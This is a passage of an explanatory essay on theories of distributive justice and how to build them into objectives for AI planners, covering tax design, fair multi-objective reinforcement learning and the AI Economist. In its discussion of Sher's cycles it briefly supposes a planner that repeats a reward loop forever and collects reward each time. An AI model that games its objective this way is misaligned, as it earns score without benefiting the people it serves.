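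Defenders of equal opportunity for welfare reply that some people did not choose their expensive tastes, just as Rosa did not choose to need a wheelchair. They think a theory that is neutral about how people should live cannot compensate Rosa while refusing to compensate these people. Sen's approach can treat the two cases differently, since moving about is a basic capability and drinking champagne is not, but only because someone has listed which capabilities are basic.

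That list also needs weights. If Rosa can cross town on three days a week and Sam cannot read, a planner has to know how much mobility is worth relative to literacy. Sen called this indexing problem serious and accepted that the weights would depend on a society's culture. The planner also has to choose a formula, and Sen noted that one could equalise an index of capabilities, apply leximin to it or judge claims by how much they add to it. Income after the costs of disability is much easier to calculate, but it covers only what money can buy, and an extra 12 does not get Rosa into a library that has no ramp.

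### Choice and luck

In one town, two people with 100 each bet 50 on a coin toss and end up with 150 and 50. In another, two people also start with 100 each, but a flood destroys half of what one has, and the other finds something worth 50 in the mud. The outcome vector is (150, 50) in both towns, so any formula applied to it gives them the same score, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

Luck egalitarians think only the second town has an injustice to correct. According to Arneson (1999), they aim to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Dworkin called the results of a deliberate gamble "option luck" and the results of risks that nobody chose to run "brute luck". Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If everyone could have bought flood cover on fair terms, going without it was a gamble.

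Anderson tests this view on an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and is badly hurt in the crash. On the strictest version, which she attributes to the philosopher Eric Rakowski, he has no claim of justice to further medical care. If he survives but loses his sight, the post office may turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind. People who give up paid work to care for children or sick relatives have also made a choice, so on the strict view they have no claim to help with the poverty that follows.

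Anderson accepts that some versions of luck egalitarianism avoid some of these problems. Arneson, for example, argued that foresight and strength of will depend partly on genes and upbringing, so society should protect imprudent people from some of their own choices. She finds this disrespectful too, because the state would be justifying compulsory insurance by telling citizens that they cannot run their own lives.

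A luck egalitarian can also say that equality is not the only value and that ordinary humanity is reason enough to treat the driver. Pomona College's course notes for *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* suggest this reply on Dworkin's behalf. The reply deals with the worst cases, but a planner would then need a second objective besides correcting bad luck, and a rule for when each applies.

### Building responsibility into the objective

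The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed a theory of fair taxation that holds people responsible for how much they want to work, but not for how much they can earn in an hour. Suppose two people can earn 20 an hour and two can earn 10. In each pair, one prefers to work 40 hours a week and the other 20. The high-wage pair earn 800 and 400, and the low-wage pair earn 400 and 200. Two people therefore have the same income of 400, although one works 40 hours at the low wage and the other works 20 hours at the high wage.

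Two principles seem to follow. People with the same tastes should end up equally well off, whatever their wage, and people with the same wage should receive the same transfer, whatever their tastes. If nobody's hours change, the first principle requires the low-wage full-timer to receive 400 more than the high-wage one, to close the gap between 800 and 400, and the low-wage part-timer to receive 200 more than the high-wage one. But the second principle requires the difference to be the same for both pairs, so no set of transfers satisfies both.

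Fleurbaey and Maniquet therefore weaken one principle or the other, then give priority to whoever is worst off on an adjusted measure. One such measure is the wage that, without taxes or transfers, would leave a person exactly as satisfied as they are now. Before any redistribution, it is 20 for both high-wage workers and 10 for both low-wage workers, so it no longer treats free time as poverty. This gives a consistent ranking that a planner can maximise. But the designer has to know people's tastes for work. Other reference points, such as a fixed wage plus a lump sum, can also rank the same people differently. The measure can also go wrong if the designer records short hours caused by bad health as a preference.

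*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) assigns each person a weight directly, without using a welfare function. The weight is how much society values giving that person one more dollar. A small tax reform that leaves revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on anything society considers relevant, including facts that have no effect on anyone's utility.

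Saez and Stantcheva consider giving zero weight to "free loaders", people who would work if there were no taxes and transfers but do not work under the present system. If 48 per cent of people work, another 32 per cent would work without the tax and transfer, and 20 per cent would not work in any case, then only 20 of the 52 non-workers in every hundred people count. The average weight on non-workers falls to 38 per cent of its utilitarian level, which lowers the best tax rate and transfer. No function of utilities alone could separate the two kinds of non-worker, since their consumption and leisure are the same. To apply these weights, however, the planner has to judge which non-workers would have worked without the tax and transfer.

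Another example puts all the weight on people from disadvantaged backgrounds. Using data on Americans born around 1980, Saez and Stantcheva calculate a best marginal tax rate of 45 per cent at the median income, against 58 per cent under a utilitarian objective. At the 99th percentile the rates are 46 and 54 per cent. The rate there is lower than the utilitarian one because 17 per cent of people above that point had parents in the poorer half, so the objective still gives weight to their income. Saez and Stantcheva call the simulations illustrative at best, because they depend on an uncertain estimate of how strongly people respond to tax.

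Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that this flexibility limits their method. It can show whether a small change is an improvement, but it has no overall score and cannot rank two tax systems that are each locally best. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, the small comparisons add up to cycles, in which one policy is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

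Saez and Stantcheva call weights libertarian if they rise with the tax a person has paid. Such weights can produce a cycle. Suppose Ida pays 10 in tax and Max pays 12.

1. Max has the higher weight, so moving 1 from Ida to Max is an improvement. Both now pay 11.
2. The planner lowers the rate on Ida's extra earnings and raises her fixed charge, so that she works more and pays 15 but is exactly as well off as before. An opposite change for a third person keeps revenue constant. Nobody gains or loses.
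3. Ida now has the higher weight, so moving 1 from Max to Ida is an improvement. She pays 14 and he pays 12.
4. The planner reverses the changes in step 2. Again nobody gains or loses, and Ida is back to paying 10.

After two improvements and no setbacks, everything is back where it started. With an ordinary welfare function, a planner's gains and losses around such a loop would cancel, but a planner rewarded for weighted gains could repeat it forever and collect reward each time.

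Sher suggests giving up the Pareto principle, following earlier work by Sen and by the lawyers and economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Suppose two policies leave everyone equally well off, but one is ranked higher because it is fairer. If everyone's income under the less fair policy then rises by a penny, everyone prefers that policy, but the fairer one still ranks higher if the ranking is continuous and the penny is small enough. A designer who wants fairness to count separately from welfare must therefore accept that it can sometimes outweigh a small loss to everyone. Sher also leaves open the possibility that some moral principles are not objectives to maximise.

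### Nozick and the history of holdings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, or received them through voluntary transfers from others who were entitled to them. If someone obtained a holding by force or fraud, he argued, justice requires correcting the wrong. Data on how much each person has can't show whether these conditions hold.

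Nozick asks readers to start with whatever distribution they think is fair. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket. A million people pay to see him play, and he earns an extra 250,000 dollars that season. Nozick sees no injustice in the new distribution, because the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. He concludes that the state can preserve any pattern of distribution only by stopping people from transferring what they own or by continually taking some of it back.

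If everyone began with 1,000 dollars, Chamberlain's earnings would raise the Gini from 0 to only 0.00025, but a planner that minimises the Gini would still have a reason to take them back. Libertarian weights do not capture Nozick's objection either. They depend on how much tax people pay, not on how they obtained their income, so a thief and a surgeon with the same income and tax bill would get the same weight.

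One reply is that the example is circular. If the fans' original shares came with a duty to pay tax on later earnings, Chamberlain was never entitled to the full 250,000. Rawls's approach also does not need constant interference, since people can plan around tax rules they know in advance. The philosopher G. A. Cohen added that the deal affects people who were not party to it. A very rich Chamberlain may gain power over others, including children not yet born, and fans who thought only about the ticket price have not agreed to that.

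The principle of rectification also limits what we can conclude from Nozick's theory about actual societies, where many holdings go back to conquest, slavery or theft. Nozick accepted that one cannot use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfers unless it is clear that rectifying such injustices could not justify it. Because we know so little about the past, he even suggested that maximising the position of the worst-off group might serve as a rough rule for making amends. His argument is strongest where records are good and the exchanges are recent and voluntary, though Cohen's point about third parties still applies in those cases.

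### Equality between people

Anderson makes a similar point about power. She thinks luck egalitarians mistake the purpose of equality. Historically, egalitarian movements opposed hierarchies in which some people could command, exclude or exploit others. On her "relational" view, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. A distribution matters insofar as it supports or undermines such relations.

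In two households, each partner has 20 to spend. In the first, both partners earn it. In the second, one partner earns 40 and gives the other half each month, but could stop at any time. The outcome vector is (20, 20) for both households, although in the second one partner lives at the mercy of the other. Anderson holds that "Private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression," so on this view a compensating payment would not help.

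She answers libertarians that such dependence restricts freedom even if nobody uses force and everyone has signed a contract. People whom others can shut out of work and social life may be able to do very little, even if they are legally free to do as they like. She therefore uses Sen's capabilities, but only those that people need to avoid oppression and to take part as equal citizens. These include health care, education, political rights and access to public places. People are not owed free card lessons, because being bad at cards does not make them anyone's inferior.

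This gives a planner a much shorter list of things to guarantee and avoids any inquiry into who deserves their misfortune. One gap, raised in the Pomona notes, concerns people with terminal illnesses or severe mental disabilities, who may be unable to live as social equals whatever care they receive. Anderson seems to need a further, humanitarian reason to help them.

An inequality index can still be a useful warning sign if equality matters for the sake of relations between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people "instrumental" egalitarians if they value equality because it fosters solidarity and community. For them, how much a gap matters depends partly on its actual effects.

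### A few very large fortunes

Wealth at the very top is a good test of the instrumental view, because it can matter a great deal politically while barely changing the Gini. Suppose ten people in a country of 50 million own 2 per cent of all its wealth, and the wealth Gini among everyone else is 0.75. When a tiny group with a share s of the total joins a population with a Gini of G, the Gini rises by about s(1 − G), so a given share adds less when everyone else is already more unequal. Including the ten raises the Gini by 0.02 × 0.25, from 0.75 to 0.755. The rise would be practically the same if one person or a thousand people owned the 2 per cent.

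Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argued in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026 that economists can no longer treat poverty as the only real problem. Citing the *World Inequality Report 2026*, he writes that the richest 0.001 per cent hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity. He expects factories staffed by AI-powered robots to concentrate wealth further. A few technology billionaires also have growing influence over news outlets and social media, which he thinks is fuelling authoritarianism. He therefore considers curbing extreme inequality essential to the survival of democracy. A basic income would not be enough, he argues, because it raises the incomes of the poorest without narrowing the gap. He proposes a "universal basic share" of the profits of the world economy, with an international agreement to prevent capital flight from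 the countries that join.

In a short opinion piece, Basu asserts the link between fortunes and authoritarianism without measuring it. How much political power money buys also depends on a country's campaign finance and media ownership rules. But the argument does not depend on envy or on anyone being poor, so a sufficientarian who dismisses gaps above the threshold still has to answer it.

A different index, GE(2), would register the fortunes. It is the generalized entropy index most sensitive to the top, and its value is about 1,000 if ten people share the 2 per cent equally and about 10,000 if one person owns it all. GE(2) doesn't measure whether the money is in a pension fund or a television network. A planner that minimised it would also neglect almost everyone else, because differences among the other 50 million people would hardly affect its score.

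Political power also complicates the objection to levelling down. Suppose a tax shrinks a huge fortune but raises no revenue, because the owner stops investing. Measured by income alone, one person has lost and nobody has gained, so the Pareto principle counts against the tax. But if everyone else now has more say in how they are governed, they have gained something that income doesn't measure.

### What a designer can add

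Some of these omissions are fairly easy to repair. A designer can subtract the costs of disability from incomes, or use a measure that distinguishes people whose incomes are low because of low wages from those who have more free time. These adjustments change only the inputs to the formula, so the planner still has one consistent score.

Rights and fair treatment fit better as constraints, which remove options before the planner compares the rest. Height predicts earnings, so a utilitarian planner would tax tall people more than short people with the same income, which most people find unfair. If the designer subtracted 5 points for unequal treatment, the planner would still discriminate whenever it gained more than 5 points by doing so. A constraint rules out the height tax however much it would raise the score. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. Saez and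 Stantcheva describe a softer rule, which allows unequal treatment only if it benefits the group that is treated worse. Limits on political spending or media ownership could similarly address Basu's worry more directly than a heavier weight on inequality.

A constraint may force the planner to give up an outcome that everyone would prefer, and two rights can conflict. A full version of Nozick's view would leave a redistributive planner almost nothing to optimise, since it forbids taking justly held property for the benefit of others, however great the benefit. A weaker version could exempt some kinds of holdings, but only if someone has reliable records of where they came from.

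Anderson's standard is the hardest to turn into either a score or a constraint on outcomes. People who stand as equals are entitled to take part in discussion, and others must listen and respond to their arguments. A planner could secure every capability on her list and still fail this standard if the people it taxed could not question its decisions or change its objective.

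## Training on a welfare function when outcomes unfold over time and by chance

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up one reward per step. A sum splits into past and future, so the best action is the one with the highest expected total reward from now on, whatever the system has already collected. Most welfare functions do not split this way, so the best action can depend on past rewards.

Suppose a planner serves two beneficiaries for two steps. It can alternate, paying (1, 0) and then (0, 1), or it can pay (0.1, 0.1) both times. Alternating gives totals of (1, 1), and the equal payments give (0.2, 0.2). But if a programmer scores each step by its lowest payment and the algorithm adds up the scores, alternating scores 0 and the equal payments score 0.2. The planner would then learn to make the equal payments, which give each beneficiary a fifth of what alternating would.

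The designer therefore has to apply the welfare function to each beneficiary's return, the sum of that beneficiary's rewards over a whole run. The best action may then depend on what each beneficiary has already received. When returns depend on chance, the designer must also decide whether to average over the possible outcomes before or after applying the function.

### Three small examples

Cousins and colleagues show that much changes even when a planner faces the same choice at every step. In their examples, the planner's objective is maximin, which means maximizing the lower of two beneficiaries' values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10.

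In the simplest example, one action gives two beneficiaries rewards of (1, 0) and the other gives them (0, 1). Always choosing the same action gives one beneficiary 10 and the other nothing. The best fixed policy chooses each action with probability one half, which gives each beneficiary an expected value of 5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic, but here every fixed deterministic policy scores 0.

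Policy iteration, a standard training method, can fail to find the even mixture. It estimates the value of the current policy, chooses the best immediate action assuming later values stay the same, and repeats. Suppose the current policy always rewards the first beneficiary. Later rewards are then worth (9, 0) today, so the method rewards the second beneficiary now, for a total of (9, 1). This gives a new policy that always rewards the second beneficiary, which reverses the imbalance, so the method switches back. The switching continues forever if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Below that, the swings shrink and the method settles on the even mixture.

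The second example adds an action with reward (2/3, 2/3). Choosing it every time gives each beneficiary 6.7, compared with 5 from mixing. Yet neither beneficiary would choose it alone, since each has another action that gives them 1. If two learning algorithms, one for each beneficiary, took turns choosing actions, both would probably stop choosing the compromise before they had measured its value properly. A planner with a welfare objective has to explore options that no beneficiary would rank first.

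In the third example, one beneficiary may begin with a head start. Without one, the planner should pay each beneficiary half the time. If the first beneficiary starts with 3, the planner should pay that beneficiary only a third of the time, which brings both to an expected value of 6. If the head start is 9 or more, the planner should always pay the second beneficiary. The situation at the moment of choice is the same in every case, but the best policy depends on where the run started.

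An inspector who sees the planner pay the second beneficiary once cannot tell whether the choice was fair, because that depends on the probabilities behind it and on the starting point. Cousins and colleagues therefore judge a learner by whole policies. At each step, their learner either takes an exploratory action or proposes a complete policy. It passes if, with high probability, every policy it proposes achieves close to the best possible welfare and it takes only a limited number of exploratory actions.

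### Averaging before or after applying the function

The even mixture is equal only on average. If the planner acts once, one beneficiary gets 1 and the other gets 0. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a sure outcome just under (0.5, 0.5), such as (0.49, 0.49). The next table scores both by Nash welfare (the geometric mean) and adds two more policies.

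The "welfare of expected returns" averages each beneficiary's return over the random outcomes, then applies the welfare function to those averages. "Expected welfare" applies the function to the returns in each outcome, then averages the results.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always (0.49, 0.49) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
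| Coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the welfare function is concave, expected welfare is at most the welfare of the expected outcomes. The two are always equal when welfare is a plain sum, so the choice between them doesn't matter in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it treats someone unfairly in every run. The two objectives can disagree even when no outcome is zero. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step problem whose scores fit total returns of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) for three actions. Choosing the first two with equal probability gives expected returns of (5, 5) and a Nash score of 5, although each run scores 3. The third action scores 4 every time.

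*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite side, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so a designer must optimise the welfare of expected returns. This argument is weak because nonlinearity explains why the two criteria differ but does not show which is fair. The paper's central theorem also shows that its training method maximises expected welfare, even though the paper rejects that criterion.

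There are better arguments for the welfare of expected returns. Both beneficiaries expect 0.5 from the flip and 0.49 from the sure outcome, so if they care only about expected reward, both would prefer the flip. A planner that maximises expected welfare chooses the sure outcome anyway. With Nash welfare, it would even choose a sure (0.01, 0.01) over the flip, cutting each beneficiary's expected reward by 98 per cent.

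The other argument comes from Diamond's case of the hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally needy patients. The first row of the table represents tossing a coin for the dose, and the last row represents always giving it to the first patient. Expected welfare is the same for both policies under any welfare function that satisfies anonymity, because one patient goes without either way. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the coin toss, which Diamond also preferred.

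The philosopher John Broome argued in "Fairness" (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one indivisible dose, the hospital cannot satisfy both, but it can toss a coin to give each an equal chance, which goes some way towards satisfying their claims equally. The result is still not perfectly fair, because only one patient gets the drug. Other considerations can also outweigh fairness, for instance if the draw takes so long that both patients die. Broome's view therefore supports lotteries when a good cannot be divided, but gives much less support to tossing a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) when (0.49, 0.49) is available.

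The welfare of expected returns misses inequality in the outcomes. It scores the first and third rows equally, although one coin always produces a winner and a loser and the other always treats the two people alike. These are Ann and Ben's coins from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem. The welfare of expected returns satisfies Pareto indifference but violates social rationality, and expected welfare does the reverse. By Harsanyi's theorem, a designer who wants anything more egalitarian than a sum has to give up one of these two conditions.

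Planners that maximise the welfare of expected returns can also fail to act on the results of their own lotteries. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina illustrated the problem with a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Once the coin has landed, the loser asks for another toss. If the mother looks only ahead, she has the same reason to toss as before, and she will never hand over the treat. She needs to remember that the loser has already had a fair chance. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) suggests a related remedy, treating unfairness as part of the outcome. Losing after a fair draw is then a different outcome from losing without one, and expected welfare can rank the toss above simply giving one child the treat. The designer must then record how the planner made its decision as well as who got what.

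Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, suggest using the welfare of expected returns for a policy that will run many times, if what matters is the balance over all those runs, and expected welfare when each run should be balanced in itself. This rule works well if the same people take part every time. Over a hundred independent tosses, each of Fan's two beneficiaries wins about 50 times, and the expected Nash welfare of their totals is about 49.7. The sure outcome would give them 49 each, so both criteria now favor the coin. If each toss involves two new patients, later tosses can't make up for a patient's loss.

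The same caution applies to Tu and colleagues' result for interchangeable participants. Their planner decides how many participants should take each action, and a random draw that ignores identity assigns the actions. In their taxi application, this gives drivers with the same starting prospects equal expected earnings. With a new draw every day, their actual earnings would probably be close too, but a single draw that fixed routes for a year could make them very unequal.

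### Giving the planner a memory

To maximize expected welfare, a planner usually needs to know what each beneficiary has received so far. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, two people first receive either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the planner then decides who gets another 4. Welfare is the lower of their two totals. A planner that remembers who received the first 4 gives the second to the other person and scores 4. Without that memory, it picks the wrong person half the time, which leaves someone with nothing, and it averages 2.

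The loss can grow with the number of people. In a similar example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users receives 1 by chance, and the planner then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. With memory, it leaves out the user who has already received 1, so everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone has 0, which makes Nash welfare 0, so expected Nash welfare is 0.1 for ten users and 0.01 for a hundred.

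The remedy is to add the running totals to the state, which is the information the planner uses to choose. The reward at each step is then the change in the welfare score, as it was for the tax planner of Zheng and colleagues. In the example with payments of 4, the first payment gives a reward of 0 because the lowest total stays at 0, and the correct second payment gives a reward of 4 because it raises that total to 4. With these changes, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise expected welfare.

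Fan and colleagues use the running totals in a different way. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. An entry is a list of estimated future rewards, one for each beneficiary. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For each available action, add the estimated future rewards to the running totals and apply the welfare function to the result.
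2. Take the action with the highest score, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. Observe the rewards that each beneficiary receives and the new state.
4. In the new state, find the action whose estimated future rewards have the highest welfare.
5. Move the table entry for the action just taken part of the way towards the observed rewards plus the discounted estimates from step 4.
6. Add the observed rewards, discounted back to the start of the run, to the running totals.

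If the totals are (4, 0) and the two available actions are expected to add (4, 0) and (0, 4), step 1 compares (8, 0) with (4, 4), and the algorithm picks the action that leads to (4, 4). But step 4 does not use the running totals, so the table describes what a planner without memory would achieve later. Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but not that the resulting policy is the best.

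They also prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare. The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a planning problem, in which the planner receives one item per step and chooses who gets it. The maximum Nash welfare is known to be hard to approximate when dividing such items, so the planning problem must be hard too. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier, because the planner can in effect split an item by giving each person a chance of receiving it.

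In 2023 experiments with Welfare Q-Learning, a simulated taxi could serve several routes, each with a separate reward. Welfare Q-Learning reached the highest Nash welfare. Training on a weighted sum completed more trips in total, but no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. A simple policy that concentrated on one route for 227 steps and then moved to the next did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning. The simple policy did worse in a second environment, where the agent gathered resources that appeared at random, because it passed by nearby resources when it was not their turn.

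Remembering each beneficiary's total greatly increases the number of states. If each of two beneficiaries can have 50 different totals, every original state becomes 2,500 states, and with ten beneficiaries it becomes almost 10¹⁷. Kim and colleagues point out that totals usually vary continuously, so exact planning becomes impractical even in a small world. Neural networks can generalise between similar totals, but they aren't guaranteed to do so correctly.

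A planner that relies on running totals has another drawback. It still needs rewards after training, as Vamplew and Foale point out, because it must keep those totals up to date, whereas an ordinary policy needs rewards only while it is learning. If a robot's rewards were measured with motion-capture cameras in a laboratory, it would need the cameras wherever it worked. If a planner served people, someone would have to keep measuring how each of them was doing.

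Replacing real rewards with estimates is risky. Suppose the planner in the example with payments of 4 cannot see the first payment and records its average, (2, 2). It will then choose wrongly half the time and score 2 on average. If a different first action would have guaranteed (3, 3), the planner should have taken it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with estimated rewards from the start if the real ones will not be available later.

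Planners that maximise the welfare of expected returns can often do without memory, but they may need to randomise, as the first bandit example showed. Training is also harder, because the value of any one choice depends on how often the planner makes every other choice. Kim and colleagues handle this by optimising the frequencies of all choices together. Their method also allows an objective with two functions, one applied to each beneficiary's return in each run and the other used to combine the resulting averages across beneficiaries. For example, a designer could take the square root of each person's return, average the results over runs, and maximise the lowest average. The square root then represents caution about risks within one life, and maximin represents concern about inequality between lives. Otsuka and Voorhoeve objected that the priority view does not distinguish these two concerns.

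### Recent results

Siddique and colleagues tested memory and randomness separately by building three versions of an algorithm that maximises a generalized Gini function. The first had neither feature, the second included running totals in the state, and the third had both running totals and randomised actions. The test tasks were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and choosing advertisements for seven products, with five training runs each. In the wildlife task, memory raised the welfare score and randomised actions raised it further.

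They also report hypervolume, which measures the range and quality of the trade-offs a method can offer rather than their fairness. For the three versions, in order, it was 2.22, 2.34 and 2.91 (in tens of thousands) in the wildlife task and 10.45, 10.51 and 10.62 (in billions) in the advertising task, where each version had a spread of about 2.4. The extra features therefore clearly help in the smaller wildlife task, but any benefit in the larger advertising task is indistinguishable from noise.

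Retraining a system for each new objective takes a lot of computation, so *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its choices as it runs. A second network estimates how much each action would add to a generalized Gini score, given the totals so far, and the system shifts probability towards actions with high estimates. One test was a harvesting game in which fairness means a balance between four crops. The table shows results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged over five training runs.

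| Method | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same policy, adjusted as it runs | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on the generalized Gini | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjusted policies raised the total by 15 per cent, but the lowest crop still earned almost nothing, even though the paper describes these policies as fair as well as efficient. This is probably because the method keeps close to the original policy, which had hardly learned to harvest the other crops. Training on the welfare function from the start did balance the crops, but it reduced the total by 31 per cent.

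A different approach keeps the usual sum of rewards and subtracts a penalty for inequality. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add such a penalty to PPO and call the result Fair-PPO. The penalty compares the average outcomes of two groups and has two parts:

penalty = α × |gap in past rewards| + β × |gap in expected future rewards|

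The first part uses the rewards from the latest run, and the second uses the system's estimates of what each group will receive. Only gaps between the groups count, so inequality within a group carries no penalty.

One test uses a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some with impaired mobility. Three learning systems choose wards, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. La Malfa and colleagues trained each version for 2,000 simulated days and tested it on 500 more. Ordinary PPO treated 105.9 patients a day, with a gap of 6.83 between the rewards of patients with and without impairments. The fairest version of Fair-PPO, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, reduced the gap to 5.31 but treated only 68.7 patients a day.

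On that comparison, the gap was 22 per cent smaller, but there were 35 per cent fewer treatments. Impaired patients may not have gained anything. Their average wait for an escort rose slightly, from 3.94 to 4.07 minutes, and an absolute gap can shrink because both groups receive less. Someone who needs treatment might well prefer a hospital using either of two rival methods, which treated more than 220 patients a day but had larger gaps, of 9.10 and 11.76.

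The penalty's effect on the number of patients treated is also uncertain. In a second comparison, which measures the gap separately for patients of high, medium and low priority, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day. Differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the drop to 68.7. A version with α = β = 0.25 had a gap of 6.98, slightly worse than with no penalty.

### A year or a lifetime

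Running totals need a starting date, and changing that date can reverse a planner's decision. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, two people have received (10, 0), and the planner can now pay (0, 10) or (5, 5). Its generalized Gini function puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower outcome and 0.2 on the higher. Suppose the earlier payment was made last year. The next table shows the welfare scores from their example, with the Gini coefficient added alongside.

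| Payment this year | This year only | Both years together |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (0, 10): welfare 2, Gini 0.5 | (10, 10): welfare 10, Gini 0 |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5): welfare 5, Gini 0 | (15, 5): welfare 7, Gini 0.25 |

With the same welfare function, a planner that evaluates each year separately splits the money, while a planner that evaluates both years together gives it all to the second person.

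Annual figures also count income differences due to age as inequality. Suppose everyone in a society earns 10 when young, 20 in middle age and 30 when old. In any year, three people at these three stages have incomes of (10, 20, 30) and a Gini of 0.22, although their lifetime incomes are identical. A planner that minimises the annual Gini would tax the old to pay the young, but this would not reduce lifetime inequality, which is already zero.

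The Gini of people's total incomes over several years is at most the average of the yearly Ginis, weighted by each year's total income. The two are equal if people keep the same ranks throughout. In 1978 the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed measuring mobility by how much inequality falls as the period grows longer. If the lifetime Gini is low but the annual Ginis are high, people often change ranks.

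A lifetime may not always be the right period to measure. Someone with no income this year cannot spend next year's unless they can borrow against it. A planner that looks only at lifetime totals would not count a decade of poverty as a harm if a decade of wealth made up for it. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised a related objection in "Equality and Time" (1989). He imagined a society in which the privileged and the poor regularly change places, so that their lives are equally good overall. Many people would still object to the inequality between them at any given time. But measuring over short periods gives people a reason to shift income between tax years.

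A designer can combine the two, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum income each month and applying the welfare function to totals over many years. The discount factor also matters because it makes early rewards count for more. If two people take turns to receive 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per turn, the discounted total is 5.3 for the person who goes first and 4.7 for the other. A planner that equalises these totals would give the second person extra turns, even though taking turns gives both the same amount after any even number of turns.

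The designer also has to choose each beneficiary's starting total. In the third example from Cousins and colleagues, one beneficiary had a head start of 3. A planner that ignored it and mixed evenly would leave the two with expected values of 7.5 and 4.5, while one that counted it would bring both to 6. Starting everyone's total at zero therefore means that the planner does not correct for earlier advantages.

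## Learned tax policy and the objectives it was given

The AI Economist, built by researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University, remains the fullest worked example of a planner trained on a social objective. It starts every agent's total at zero coins and scores the economy by what each agent has accumulated. Zheng and colleagues described it in 2020 and published a revised version in *Science Advances* in 2022. Both versions report that the planner beat a well-known formula from tax theory. The value of those gains depends on the two scores the planner maximised, and both scores have properties that few people would choose on purpose.

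### An economy of builders and gatherers

In the main experiments, four agents move around a 25-by-25 grid, collecting wood and stone. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. Agents can also sell each other wood and stone for up to 10 coins a unit. Other experiments use ten agents on a larger grid.

Every action costs effort, and building costs ten times as much as moving or gathering. An agent's utility is

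u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the number of coins it has and L is its total effort so far. The exponent is 1 minus 0.23, the paper's setting for how quickly money loses its value. An extra coin is worth 15 per cent less to an agent with twice as many coins.

The agents learn to specialise without being programmed to. Those with low building skill gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent buys them and builds. Without taxes, this agent works the most and ends up with far more coins than the others.

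A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points from 0 to 100, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner's inputs include market prices and what each agent owns, but not the agents' skill levels. All agents face the same schedule and share the revenue equally.

### Training on two levels

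If the planner sets high rates at random while the agents are still clumsy, they spend effort, lose most of their earnings and learn to do nothing. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues introduce the difficulties gradually:

1. The agents train without taxes while the cost of effort rises to its full level.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10 per cent on every rate, and the cap rises to 100 per cent. The planner's choices are still largely random, so the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
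3. The randomness fades and the planner begins to improve its score. The agents keep learning alongside it, and the taxed phase lasts a billion steps in total.

When the randomness faded too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the behavior of badly adapted agents was misleading evidence of what each tax schedule would do.

The discount factor is 0.998 per step, so a rise in the social score at the end of the 1,000 steps counts for 14 per cent of an equal rise at the start. This rewards the planner for raising the score early as well as for finishing with a high one.

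### The Saez tax

The planner had three policies to beat. One was no tax at all, and another was the US federal schedule for single people in 2018, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. The third and most demanding was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at any income z:

rate = (1 − w) / (1 − w + a × e)

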